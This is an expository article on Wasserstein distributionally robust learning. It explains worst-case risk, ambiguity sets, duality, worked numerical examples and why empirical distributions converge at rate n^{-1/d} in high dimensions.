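# Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Learning: When Training Against the Worst Case Converges Slowly with Dimension, and When Evaluation Does Not

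## Worst-case training and what a convergence rate measures

Distributionally robust learning chooses a model by its performance under the worst probability distribution in some set, instead of its average performance on the data. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. In machine learning, the set usually contains the distributions close to the training data, so the method guards against future data that differ somewhat from the training data.

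That protection can require a lot of data. Researchers often measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least average distance that mass must move to turn one distribution into another. The standard bounds for this distance shrink like $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the number of dimensions of the variable whose distribution may shift. When $d$ is in the dozens, more data hardly tightens these bounds. How much of this slowness is unavoidable depends on what one wants to learn from the data.

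### Loss, risk and ordinary training

A loss $\ell(\theta; z)$ is a number that measures how badly a model $\theta$ does on an example $z$. If the model predicts drug doses, the loss might be the squared gap between the predicted dose and the right one. The risk of the model is its expected loss under a distribution $P$:

$$R(P,\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}[\ell(\theta; z)].$$

The true distribution $P$ is unknown, and training uses a sample of $n$ independent examples from it. The usual estimate of $P$ is the empirical distribution $P_n$, which puts weight $1/n$ on each example. The risk under $P_n$ is the average loss on the sample. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization, picks the model that minimizes this average.

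Even if the population never changes, a trained model tends to do worse on it than on the training sample. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give a short argument for why. If someone fixes a model before seeing the sample, its average loss is too high on some samples and too low on others, and over many samples the errors cancel. Training instead compares many models and keeps the one with the lowest average loss, which may be low partly by luck. The average loss of the chosen model is therefore, in expectation, no higher than the lowest risk that any model in the class can achieve, while its true risk is never below that level. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it affects only models chosen using the data.

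More data removes the optimizer's curse but does not protect against a change in the population. *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances* (Lee and Raginsky, 2017) shows this with an example of two models. The training data lie uniformly between 0 and 1, although values up to 2 can occur. The first model has a loss of 1 everywhere. The second has a loss of 0 below 1 and a large loss, say 100, from 1 upwards. Ordinary training always picks the second model, however many examples it has. But if 2 percent of the population moves above 1, the second model's risk rises from 0 to 2, twice the risk of the first.

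A similar problem can occur even if the population doesn't drift. If a model has a loss of 0.1 on 95 percent of people and a loss of 2 on the other 5 percent, its average loss is about 0.2, which hides the high loss on the smaller group. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) starts from this problem and stresses that the people training the model often have no record of who belongs to which group. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) cites many earlier reports of models that performed worse on new populations, in fields including speech recognition, essay scoring and wildlife monitoring. Some of the drops occurred on new test data that researchers had built by nearly the same process as the old.

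### A minimum over models of a maximum over distributions

The robust alternative replaces the single distribution $P_n$ with a set $\mathcal{A}$ of distributions, the ambiguity set, and solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q \in \mathcal{A}}\ R(Q,\theta).$$

The inner maximum is the worst-case risk of the model $\theta$. (Strictly it is a supremum, since no single distribution need attain it.)

A commuter can drive to work or take the train. Driving takes 30 minutes in dry weather and 70 in rain, and the train always takes 40. It rained on 10 percent of the days she recorded, so driving averages 34 minutes and ordinary training would choose it. If the ambiguity set contains every weather pattern in which it rains on at most 30 percent of days, the worst-case risk is 42 minutes for driving and still 40 for the train, so the robust choice is the train. If it then keeps raining on 10 percent of days,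 her commute will average six minutes longer than if she drove. With a cap of 20 percent instead of 30, the worst case for driving is only 38 minutes, so the robust choice is to drive. The robust choice therefore depends on the size of the ambiguity set, which the formula does not determine.

Kuhn and colleagues' tutorial describes the problem as a game in which the decision-maker moves first and a fictitious adversary, "nature", then picks the distribution. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) uses this order of moves to distinguish the field from classical robust statistics, where the adversary has already corrupted the training data and the statistician tries to undo the damage. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) similarly distinguishes among sampling error, distribution shift between training and use, and contaminated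 training data. It argues that worst-case training is best suited to sampling error and shift, since both do their harm after the model is chosen.

Early work used ambiguity sets containing all distributions with a given mean and variance, many of which are implausible. Most current work uses a ball, which contains every distribution within a distance $\varepsilon$ (the radius) of a centre, usually the empirical distribution. At radius zero, the ball contains only its centre, and the method reduces to ordinary training. At a very large radius, the method protects against highly implausible distributions and performs worse on likely ones.

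The radius can do two rather different jobs, and I think it's fair to say that much of the confusion about rates starts here.

The radius of the Wasserstein ball can be chosen to cover sampling error, which is the gap between the empirical distribution $P_n$ and the distribution $P$ that produced the sample. In that case, it should shrink as the sample grows. If the radius is meant to cover a change in the population, it should stay fixed, because more data from the old population does not reduce the difference between the old population and the new one.

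### What a rate measures

A convergence rate describes how fast an error falls as $n$ grows. A typical result has the form

$$\text{error} \le C\, n^{-r},$$

with a constant $C$ and an exponent $r$. To halve the right-hand side, one has to multiply $n$ by $2^{1/r}$.

| Rate | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as much | 100 times |
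| $n^{-1/4}$ | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| $n^{-1/d}$ | $2^d$ times | $10^d$ times |
| $n^{-1/d}$ with $d = 10$ | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |

Ten dimensions is not many, and convergence at the $n^{-1/d}$ rate is much slower when $d = 100$. Increasing the number of examples from one to a million then reduces $n^{-1/d}$ from 1 to about 0.87, while $n^{-1/2}$ falls to 0.001. At the $n^{-1/d}$ rate, the number of examples needed to reach a given error grows exponentially with $d$, which statisticians call the curse of dimensionality.

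The exponent doesn't reflect the constant factor, which can matter more at realistic sample sizes. A bound of $50\,n^{-1/2}$ is larger than a bound of $n^{-1/4}$ until $n$ passes 6.25 million. The constant can also depend on the dimension. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) proves a "dimension-free" $n^{-1/2}$ rate, but the constant includes a measure of the richness of the model class. For the parametric models the paper considers, that measure grows like the square root of the number of parameters.

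The rate $n^{-1/2}$ is called parametric because it is the usual rate for estimating a fixed, finite list of unknown numbers, such as a mean. A nonparametric rate, such as $n^{-1/d}$, has an exponent that gets closer to zero as $d$ grows. It typically arises when the unknown is a whole function or distribution.

An upper bound guarantees that a method's error is no larger than the bound under the stated conditions, but the error may be smaller. A slowly converging upper bound therefore doesn't show that the method itself converges slowly. Duchi and colleagues prove an upper bound for their training method that weakens quickly as the dimension $d$ grows, yet in their experiments the method reached low worst-case losses even when $d$ was large, and they suspect that the bound is conservative.

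A lower bound shows that the error must be at least a certain size. Some lower bounds apply only to one procedure, while others apply to every possible procedure and determine the minimax rate, the best rate that any procedure can guarantee over a stated family of distributions. (The "worst case" in minimax is over the possible true distributions, not over an ambiguity set.) *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) gives lower bounds of both kinds for approximating an unknown distribution in Wasserstein distance. Except in low dimensions, the empirical distribution converges at the rate $n^{-1/d}$, and in general neither a sharper proof nor a better estimator can improve on that rate.

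The lower bound depends on the stated family of distributions. *Empirical Optimal Transport between Different Measures Adapts to Lower Complexity* (2022) notes that for very smooth distributions, some estimators come close to a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, but they require more computation. The task matters even more, because a lower bound for recovering an entire distribution does not apply to learning a single number about it, such as the risk of one model.

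### Three goals that share a vocabulary

Papers on worst-case training use the same balls and distances for at least three goals, and the convergence rate depends on the goal.

One goal is to bound the ordinary risk of a trained model. Here the population $P$ is fixed and the ball accounts for the finite sample, so the worst-case risk around $P_n$ serves as a cautious estimate of the risk under $P$. A ball large enough to contain $P$ makes this estimate safe, but it needs a radius of order $n^{-1/d}$. The goal does not require the ball to contain $P$, so this slow rate often comes from the method of proof. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, shows that under suitable conditions a radius of about $n^{-1/2}$ is enough, up to a smaller leftover term. Le and Malick remove the leftover term for a broad range of bounded problems, and *Wasserstein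 Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) obtains the $n^{-1/2}$ radius for linear predictions of quantiles.

Another goal is to train a model whose worst-case risk is near the lowest possible for a fixed amount of shift, so the radius no longer shrinks with $n$. Our commuter has this goal if she wants the best route for a climate with up to 30 percent rain and has only a sample of days to go on. The natural measure is the excess worst-case risk, which is the trained model's worst-case risk around the true $P$ minus the lowest in its class. Lee and Raginsky bound this excess at order $n^{-1/2}$ for Wasserstein balls, provided that the data and losses are bounded, the losses do not change too steeply with the input, and the model class is not too rich. Duchi and colleagues protect every sufficiently large subpopulation instead of a Wasserstein ball, and their guarantee converges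 more slowly as the dimension grows. The effect of dimension on the rate therefore depends on the ambiguity set and the conditions on the losses, even for this one goal.

The remaining goal is to estimate the worst-case risk of one finished model. For example, a hospital that has bought a dosing model may only want to know how badly it could perform on some group of patients before using it. The hospital is not searching over models and can use test data that played no part in training, so the optimizer's curse does not arise from the choice of model. Li and colleagues study this problem for subpopulations and show that, under their conditions, an estimate can converge at $n^{-1/2}$ even when a function they must learn along the way converges only at $n^{-1/3}$. They contrast this with "nonparametric" $n^{-1/d}$ rates for training, for which they cite Duchi and colleagues. Both rates are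 upper bounds, so the comparison gives good reason to think that evaluation needs relatively little data, but much weaker reason to think that training must need a lot.

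## The Wasserstein distance and the worst case it allows

Computer scientists often call the Wasserstein distance the earth mover's distance, because it measures the effort of turning one pile of earth into another. In their tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues date the study of such transport problems to Gaspard Monge in 1781 and their modern formulation to Leonid Kantorovich in 1942.

### Transport plans

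A transport plan specifies how much mass goes from each starting point to each destination. Suppose that $P$ puts a third of its mass on each of the points −1, 1 and 2, while $Q$ puts a third on each of −2, 1 and 3. One plan moves the mass at −1 to −2, leaves the mass at 1 where it is, and moves the mass at 2 to 3. The average distance travelled is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3. A worse plan sends −1 to 1, 1 to 3 and 2 to −2, for an average of 8/3. There are infinitely many plans, because a plan can split the mass at one point among several destinations, but none has an average below 2/3. The Wasserstein distance of order 1 between $P$ and $Q$ is therefore 2/3.

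In general, a plan $\pi$ is a joint distribution of two points $z$ and $z'$, in which $z$ on its own follows $P$ and $z'$ on its own follows $Q$. The distance of order $p$ is

$$W_p(P,Q) = \Big(\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\,\|z-z'\|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The points can be vectors with $d$ entries, and $\|\cdot\|$ can be any norm, such as ordinary straight-line length.

The order $p$ determines how heavily long moves count compared with short ones. At order 2, moving mass twice as far counts four times as much. In the example, the average squared distance under the best plan is also 2/3, so the distance of order 2 is √(2/3), or about 0.82. For any two distributions, the distance of order 2 is at least as large as the distance of order 1, so a ball of order 2 lies inside the ball of order 1 with the same centre and radius.

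Users can also choose which parts of an example may change. In *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026) set the distance between examples with different labels to infinity, so only the inputs can shift. The dimension $d$ then counts only the inputs.

### The same distance as a gap between expectations

The distance of order 1 has a second form, which involves no transport at all:

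$$W_1(P,Q) = \sup_{f\,:\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le 1}\ \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[f] - \mathbb{E}_P[f]\big\}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ is the Lipschitz constant of $f$, the largest ratio of a change in its value to the change in its input. By this formula, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, the Wasserstein distance is the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, among functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1.

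No such function can give a gap larger than the transport distance. For any plan $\pi$ from $P$ to $Q$, the gap in expectations is the average of $f(z') - f(z)$ over the plan. Each difference is at most $\|z'-z\|$ because $f$ has slope at most 1, so the gap is at most the average distance travelled. By the theorem, the largest gap over all such functions equals the smallest average distance over all plans.

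In the example, both distributions have a mean of 2/3, so $f(z)=z$ gives a gap of zero. But $f(z)=|z|$ has an average of 4/3 under $P$ and 2 under $Q$, a gap of 2/3. This gap is a lower bound on the transport cost of any plan, so the plan with a cost of 2/3 is optimal.

The $n^{-1/d}$ rate is slow because the class of functions with bounded slope is very large in high dimensions. As Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) explain in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, two distributions are close in the Wasserstein distance only if every such function has a similar average under both. If we cut a cube with sides of length 1 into cells with sides of length 0.1, a function can either rise from 0 at the walls of each cell to 0.05 at the centre or fall to −0.05, and every combination of rises and falls has a Lipschitz constant of 1. In one dimension there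 are ten cells and 1,024 combinations. In two dimensions there are 100 cells and $2^{100}$ combinations, and in ten dimensions there are 10 billion cells. A sample of a million examples leaves nearly all of those 10 billion cells empty, so a function that rises in the occupied cells and falls in the empty ones can have a much higher average on the sample than in the population.

The risk of a single model involves only one function, its loss. If that loss has a Lipschitz constant $L$, dividing it by $L$ gives a function in the class, and so

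$$|R(Q,\theta) - R(P,\theta)| \le L\cdot W_1(P,Q).$$

This inequality implies that a model has similar risks under two distributions that are close, but its risks can also be similar when the distributions are far apart. In the example, a model with loss $z+2$ has the same risk under $P$ and $Q$, even though the distance between them is 2/3. An argument that first bounds the distance and then applies the inequality limits how much the mean of every function of bounded slope can differ between the two distributions, which is much more than the risk of one model requires.

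### Replacing a budget with a price

Finding the worst-case risk over a Wasserstein ball looks hard at first, because the ball contains continuous distributions as well as discrete ones, and no finite list of numbers describes them all. Kuhn and colleagues note in their tutorial that even checking whether a given distribution belongs to the ball can be computationally intractable in high dimensions. For example, it is already intractable to compute the distance between a uniform distribution on a high-dimensional cube and a distribution on two points.

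A duality theorem nevertheless reduces the outer problem to a search over one number:

$$\sup_{Q\,:\,W_p(Q,P_n)\le\varepsilon} R(Q,\theta)\;=\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon^p + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \sup_{z'}\big[\ell(\theta;z') - \lambda\|z'-z_i\|^p\big]\Big\}.$$

On the left-hand side, an adversary may move the mass of the $n$ examples anywhere, provided that the average transport cost is at most $\varepsilon^p$. The power $p$ appears because the Wasserstein distance takes the $p$-th root of the average cost. The right-hand side replaces this limit with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of transport cost. For each example $z_i$, the adversary looks for the destination $z'$ with the highest loss after subtracting the penalty. The term $\lambda\varepsilon^p$ is the penalty for an average transport cost of $\varepsilon^p$, the most that the left-hand side allows.

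Under a shared budget, moving one example further leaves less for the others, so the adversary has to plan all the moves together. Putting a penalty on each move instead simplifies the problem, because the best destination for one example then no longer depends on the rest. Only the penalty rate still has to be chosen for all the examples together.

Any $\lambda \ge 0$ gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk. For each distribution $Q$ in the ball, there is a transport plan from the data to $Q$ whose average distance moved, raised to the power $p$ before averaging, is at most $\varepsilon^p$. If the penalty for each move is $\lambda$ times this powered distance, the risk under $Q$ equals the average of the loss minus the penalty, plus the average penalty. The first average is at most the average of the $n$ separate maxima, and the second is at most $\lambda\varepsilon^p$.

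It is harder to show that some price gives the exact answer. In *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022) do so by treating the worst-case risk as a function of the budget. Suppose that the adversary can reach one distribution at cost 1 and another at cost 3. An equal mixture of the two costs at most 2, and its risk is the average of their risks. The worst-case risk at budget 2 is therefore at least the average of the worst-case risks at budgets 1 and 3, so the curve is concave, meaning that it bends downwards. A concave curve lies below its tangent lines and touches each of them, so the lowest tangent line at a given budget gives the height of the curve there. The price $\lambda$ is the slope of that line, which is the rate at which the worst-case risk rises as the budget grows.

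Earlier proofs used more advanced mathematics or stronger conditions. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, for instance, worked with distances of order 1 around an empirical distribution. The proof by Zhang and colleagues covers any transport cost and any centre, as long as one can choose the best destination separately for each starting point. That condition holds very widely, including for ordinary distances between vectors.

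The search over $\lambda$ is easy because the expression in braces is convex in $\lambda$, so any local minimum is global. The inner search over $z'$ may be much harder, since $z'$ has $d$ dimensions and the loss can have many peaks. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn identify a large class of losses for which the whole problem becomes a finite convex program. Their main condition is that the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions. For a piecewise linear loss and suitable norms, the problem is a linear program.

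Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, prove that if any distribution attains the worst case, then one supported on at most $n+1$ points does. It is formed by moving each example to a single point, except that one example's mass may be split between two points.

### A worked example with three data points

In this example, the data are −1, 1 and 2, and the radius is $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The loss depends only on the data point, to keep the arithmetic short.

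With the loss $|z|$, the average on the data is 4/3. At order 1, moving a point away from zero adds one unit of loss per unit of distance, and the adversary incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ for the same distance. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the adversary's net gain grows without limit as the point moves farther, so the right-hand side is infinite. If $\lambda$ is 1 or more, the adversary gains nothing by moving points, and the right-hand side is $0.5\lambda + 4/3$. This is minimized at $\lambda = 1$, so the worst-case risk is $4/3 + 0.5 \approx 1.83$.

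Many distributions attain this value. The adversary can push all three points outwards by 0.5, move only one point, from 2 to 3.5, or move 0.5 percent of the total mass from 2 to a point 100 units to the right. Each choice moves the mass by 0.5 on average and raises the risk by 0.5.

Now take the loss $z^2$, which has an average of 2 on the data, and use order 2. The budget is $\varepsilon^2 = 0.25$. For a price above 1, the most profitable destination for a point $z$ is $\lambda z/(\lambda-1)$, where the loss after transport charges is $\lambda z^2/(\lambda-1)$. Averaging over the data gives the expression

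$$0.25\,\lambda + \frac{2\lambda}{\lambda-1}.$$

| Price λ | Cost of the budget | Average loss after charges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3.00 | 3.75 |
| 3.83 | 0.96 | 2.71 | 3.66 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 2.22 | 4.72 |

Every row gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk. The lowest total, 3.66 at $\lambda = 1 + 2\sqrt2$, equals that risk. At this $\lambda$, the adversary multiplies every point by about 1.35, so the data become −1.35, 1.35 and 2.71. Their average square is 3.66, and the average squared move is exactly 0.25.

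The answer also equals $(\sqrt2 + 0.5)^2$, where √2 is the root of the average squared loss on the original data. This is a special case of a formula for linear regression. Stefansson and colleagues show that for squared loss at order 2, the worst-case risk is

$$\Big(\sqrt{\text{average squared error on the data}} + \varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\Big)^2,$$

where $\beta$ contains the coefficients of the model and $\|\beta\|_*$ is the most that the prediction can change per unit of movement in the inputs. The example corresponds to a model with a single coefficient of 1 and labels of 0. Such formulas turn the worst case into an ordinary training loss with a penalty on the coefficients.

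### When a small ball has an infinite worst case

In these examples, the order of the distance matched the growth of the loss. With the squared loss and a distance of order 1, the worst-case risk is infinite at every positive radius.

The adversary can exploit the mismatch by moving very little mass very far. Suppose he moves 0.5 percent of the total mass from 2 to 102. The average distance is 0.005 × 100 = 0.5, which is within the budget, but the risk rises by 52. If he moves a tenth as much mass ten times as far, the average distance is still 0.5, but the risk rises by 502. He can raise the risk without limit this way, and a smaller radius only means that he has to move the mass further. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use the same construction, with all the data at zero, to show that the worst-case risk need not approach the true risk as the radius shrinks.

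The dual formula gives the same answer. At order 1, a squared loss eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of the distance, so the inner maximum is infinite for every $\lambda$. At order 2, the penalty is $\lambda$ times the squared distance, which grows as quickly as the loss, so a large enough $\lambda$ keeps the maximum finite.

Gao and Kleywegt turn this into a general test. They compare how fast the loss grows at large distances with the distance raised to the power $p$. The worst-case risk is finite if the ratio of the two is bounded, and infinite for every positive radius if it is not. They conclude that the order $p$ should be high enough for the distance term to grow at least as fast as the loss. For this reason, Stefansson and colleagues study squared loss only at orders of 2 or higher.

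Another remedy is to limit where the data can lie. If all values must be between −100 and 100, the worst case for the squared loss at order 1 is finite but still 53, compared with an average of 2 on the data. The adversary reaches it by moving about half a percent of the mass from 2 to 100 and leaving the rest in place. The resulting distribution sits on four points, one more than the data, as Gao and Kleywegt's theorem allows. With limits of −1,000 and 1,000, the worst case would be 503. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the limits the user chooses rather than on the three data points.

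Whether this is a defect depends on the application. The tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues counts it as an advantage that the ball includes "black swans", which are rare, devastating events absent from the sample. An insurer may want this protection. Someone who expects only modest measurement errors has little reason to train against a case with half a percent of the data at the edge of the possible range, so a higher order is more appropriate.

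Losses that jump cause a different problem. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a loss that is 0 at zero and 1 everywhere else, with all the data at zero. The worst-case risk is 0 at radius zero. At any positive radius it is 1, which is finite but the largest value this loss can take, because the adversary can move all the mass a tiny distance off zero. Classification error, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary between two classes, has the same problem for any examples that lie exactly on the boundary.

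### Order infinity and adversarial training

As the order increases, the distance gives long moves more weight relative to short ones. In the limit, it depends only on the longest move in the plan. The ball of order infinity with radius $\varepsilon$ therefore contains the distributions that the adversary can reach without moving any positive amount of mass further than $\varepsilon$.

He can no longer save on one example in order to spend more on another, so the problem separates without a price. For ordinary distances between vectors, Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case risk is

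$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \sup_{\|z'-z_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;z').$$

Minimizing this quantity over models is adversarial training, a method developed to protect classifiers against small malicious changes to their inputs. It changes each training example within a fixed distance to make the loss as large as possible, then adjusts the model to reduce that loss. In practice, the search for the worst change is often approximate, and the method then minimizes a loss lower than the true worst case.

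With the three data points and the squared loss, the adversary moves the points to −1.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the worst-case risk is 3.58. The risk was higher at order 2, at 3.66, because the adversary could move two of the points by only 0.35 and so move the point at 2, where the loss rises most steeply, by 0.71.

Stefansson and colleagues show that this comparison holds for linear regression with squared loss at every order from 2 to infinity. The worst-case risk is always the risk under an adversary who perturbs each training input separately. At a finite order, the adversary may perturb some inputs more than others, subject to a limit on the combined size of the perturbations. At order infinity, each input's perturbation has the same limit.

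Their adversary moves an input but keeps its original label, as is usual in adversarial training. This is reasonable if the correct label does not change within the radius. For example, an image of a cat with slightly altered pixels still shows a cat. With a larger radius, the method may train the model to give the original label to inputs for which that label is wrong.

### Sets that only reweight the data

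Many ambiguity sets do not involve distance between data points at all. They compare the probability that a new distribution assigns to each point with the probability under the reference distribution. If $Q$ gives the weight $q_i$ to example $i$, which has weight $1/n$ in the empirical distribution, the ratio is $nq_i$. An f-divergence, which many authors call a φ-divergence, applies a convex function $\phi$ with $\phi(1)=0$ to these ratios and averages the results:

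$$D_\phi(Q,P_n) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi(nq_i).$$

The best-known case is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with $\phi(t)=t\log t$. A ball under this divergence contains only distributions that reweight the observed examples, so the adversary cannot add new ones.

For the data −1, 1 and 2, no reweighting can raise the average of $|z|$ above 2, the largest value in the sample, but the worst case over a Wasserstein ball keeps growing with the radius. The difference is greater for the model in Lee and Raginsky's example that incurs losses only outside the range of the training data. Its risk is zero under every reweighting, but a Wasserstein ball includes distributions in which some of the data has moved to where the loss is high.

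Some other divergences do let mass appear at new points. Gao and Kleywegt mention the Burg entropy, which lets the adversary move a certain share of the mass anywhere. That share depends on the radius but not on the distance moved, so the adversary can move as much mass to an extreme point as to a nearby one.

Ignoring distance can also make a ball include the wrong distributions. Gao and Kleywegt illustrate this with a photograph taken by a device that loses some contrast. They summarize each image by the share of its pixels at each of 256 levels of grey, then compare the faded image with the true one and with a version too dark to show much detail.

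| Difference from the faded image | True image | Very dark image |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 5.05 | 2.33 |
| Wasserstein distance of order 1 | 30.7 | 84.0 |

Any Kullback–Leibler ball around the faded image that is large enough to include the true image also includes the dark one. A Wasserstein ball with a radius of 40 includes the true image and excludes the dark one. Losing contrast moves many pixels by only a few levels, so the Wasserstein distance between the faded and true images is small. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the share of pixels at each level separately, so it does not depend on whether pixels moved to a neighbouring level or to the other end of the scale.

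Reweighting is the better model when the concern is a different mix of the same kinds of cases. A hospital that expects more elderly patients next year, but has already treated many of them, doesn't need to consider kinds of patient it has never seen. Duchi and colleagues protect subpopulations of this type. If a group must make up at least a share α of the population, focusing on it increases the weight of any example by a factor of at most 1/α. With the three data points and α = 2/3, no point can have a weight above one half, and the worst-case average of $|z|$ is 1.5.

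Reweighting sets are less suitable for covering sampling error in continuous data. Every distribution in a Kullback–Leibler ball around the sample gives positive probability to the sample points, but a continuous distribution gives zero probability to each point. As Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note, the ball therefore contains a continuous true distribution with probability zero, whatever its radius. A Wasserstein ball around the sample contains the true distribution if its radius is at least the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the true distribution.

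## How slowly a sample approaches its source, and the guarantee that inherits this rate

We cannot compute the distance from the empirical distribution $P_n$ to the true distribution $P$, because $P$ is unknown. But probability theory gives the typical size of this distance, which depends mainly on the dimension $d$.

### The rate in each dimension

*On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) gives the standard bounds for every sample size, dimension and order. For order 1, if $P$ does not have very heavy tails, the expected distance is at most a constant times the rate in this table.

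| Dimension | Rate | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as much |
| 2 | $n^{-1/2}\log(1+n)$ | somewhat more than 4 times |
| 3 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 times |
| any $d$ above 2 | $n^{-1/d}$ | $2^d$ times |

Two dimensions are the borderline case. Ajtai, Komlós and Tusnády had already shown that for the uniform distribution on a square, the distance is of order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ with high probability, so a bound covering all distributions must include a logarithmic factor. The general bound has a factor of $\log n$ rather than $\sqrt{\log n}$, and Fournier and Guillin leave open whether the smaller factor suffices for every distribution. The practical difference from one dimension is small, since $\sqrt{\log n}$ is about 3.7 at a million examples.

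Heavy tails can slow convergence further. Let $q > 1$ be such that $\|z\|^q$ has finite expectation. The full bound has an extra term of $n^{-(q-1)/q}$, which comes from rare, distant values. Suppose $P$ puts about $1/n$ of its mass further than $n^{1/q}$ from the origin. A sample of $n$ examples will often contain nothing from that region. The missing mass then has to travel a distance of order $n^{1/q}$, which adds about $n^{1/q}/n = n^{-(q-1)/q}$ to the average distance.

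This extra term dominates only if heavy tails force $q$ below 2 in one or two dimensions, or below $d/(d-1)$ in higher dimensions. With $d=10$ the threshold is 1.11, so the tails would have to be heavy enough that moments only slightly above the first are infinite. Outliers are therefore rarely the reason for slow convergence in high dimensions, which can be just as slow for data confined to a cube.

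### Why the rate changes after two dimensions

Fournier and Guillin's proof, which builds on an idea of Dereich, Scheutzow and Schottstedt, compares the sample with $P$ at many scales. Suppose all the data lie in a cube with sides of length 1. Halving every side cuts it into $2^d$ smaller cubes, and doing this $j$ times gives $2^{dj}$ cubes with sides of length $2^{-j}$.

One way to turn $P_n$ into $P$ is to correct the large cubes first. If the left half of the space has too many examples, some mass has to move a long way to the right half. Once each large cube has the right total, mass only needs to move a shorter distance, between the smaller cubes inside it. At each scale, the total mass times distance moved is at most a constant times the cubes' side length times the amount of mass in the wrong cube.

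Chance determines how much mass that is. If a cube $F$ has probability $P(F)$, the share of the sample that falls in it is off by at most $\sqrt{P(F)/n}$ on average. Adding up these errors over all $2^{dj}$ cubes gives at most $2^{dj/2}/\sqrt n$, and the total can never exceed 2, because each distribution has a total mass of 1. Multiplying by the side length and adding up over the scales gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,W_1(P_n,P)\ \le\ C\sum_{j\ge 1} 2^{-j}\,\min\Big\{2,\ \frac{2^{dj/2}}{\sqrt n}\Big\}.$$

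In one dimension, the terms get smaller as the cubes shrink, so the largest cubes account for most of the sum, which is of order $n^{-1/2}$. In two dimensions, the shorter distances exactly offset the larger counting errors, so every scale contributes the same amount. About $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ scales matter before there are as many cubes as examples, which produces the logarithm.

In three or more dimensions, the terms grow as the cubes shrink. In ten dimensions, each halving of the side length multiplies them by 16. The terms stop growing when there are about as many cubes as examples, at a side length of $n^{-1/d}$, and then halve at every step. The sum is therefore of the same order as its largest term, $n^{-1/d}$.

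With 1,048,576 examples in ten dimensions, there are as many cubes as examples after only two halvings, when the sides are still ¼ long. Shrinking the sides to ⅛ with one example per cube would take about a billion examples.

Using a single grid instead of all the scales gives a bound of only $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, even with the best cell size, because any mass in the wrong cell might have to cross the entire cube.

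### A lower bound from covering the cube

So far, $n^{-1/d}$ is only an upper bound. A short argument about volumes shows that the distance really is this large for some distributions.

Let $P$ be the uniform distribution on the unit cube and let $Q$ be any distribution that sits on $n$ points. Draw a ball of radius $r$ around each point. If $v_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, each of these balls has a volume of $v_d r^d$, so together they cover a volume of at most $n v_d r^d$. Now choose $r$ so that this equals one half. At least half the mass of $P$ then lies outside every ball, which means that it is at least $r$ away from every point of $Q$. Any plan that turns $P$ into $Q$ has to move this half by at least $r$, and therefore

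$$W_1(P,Q)\ \ge\ \frac r2,\qquad r=(2nv_d)^{-1/d}.$$

In ten dimensions, $v_d$ is about 2.55. With $n=1{,}000$, the radius $r$ is 0.43 and the distance is at least 0.21. With $n=1{,}000{,}000$, the radius is 0.21 and the distance is at least 0.11.

These values ignore how far the mass travels beyond $r$. The average distance travelled equals the integral, over all $r$, of the share of mass that travels further than $r$, and that share is at least $1-nv_dr^d$. Integrating gives the sharper bound

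$$W_1(P,Q)\ \ge\ \frac{d}{d+1}\,(nv_d)^{-1/d}.$$

This roughly doubles both values, to 0.41 and 0.21, without changing the rate. The next table compares the sharper bound with the crudest approximation, which puts all the mass at the centre of the cube.

| Dimension | All mass at the centre | At least, with 1,000 points | At least, with 1,000,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
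| 10 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 2.88 | 2.30 | 2.15 |

In 100 dimensions, a million points cannot reduce the distance by much more than a quarter compared with a single point.

The argument does not require the points to be random, so the bound also holds for points placed as well as possible with full knowledge of $P$. In their tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues cite this fact from the theory of quantization, which studies how to approximate a distribution by a fixed number of points. They find it surprising that the empirical distribution achieves the same rate, even though its points are random and it uses no knowledge of $P$.

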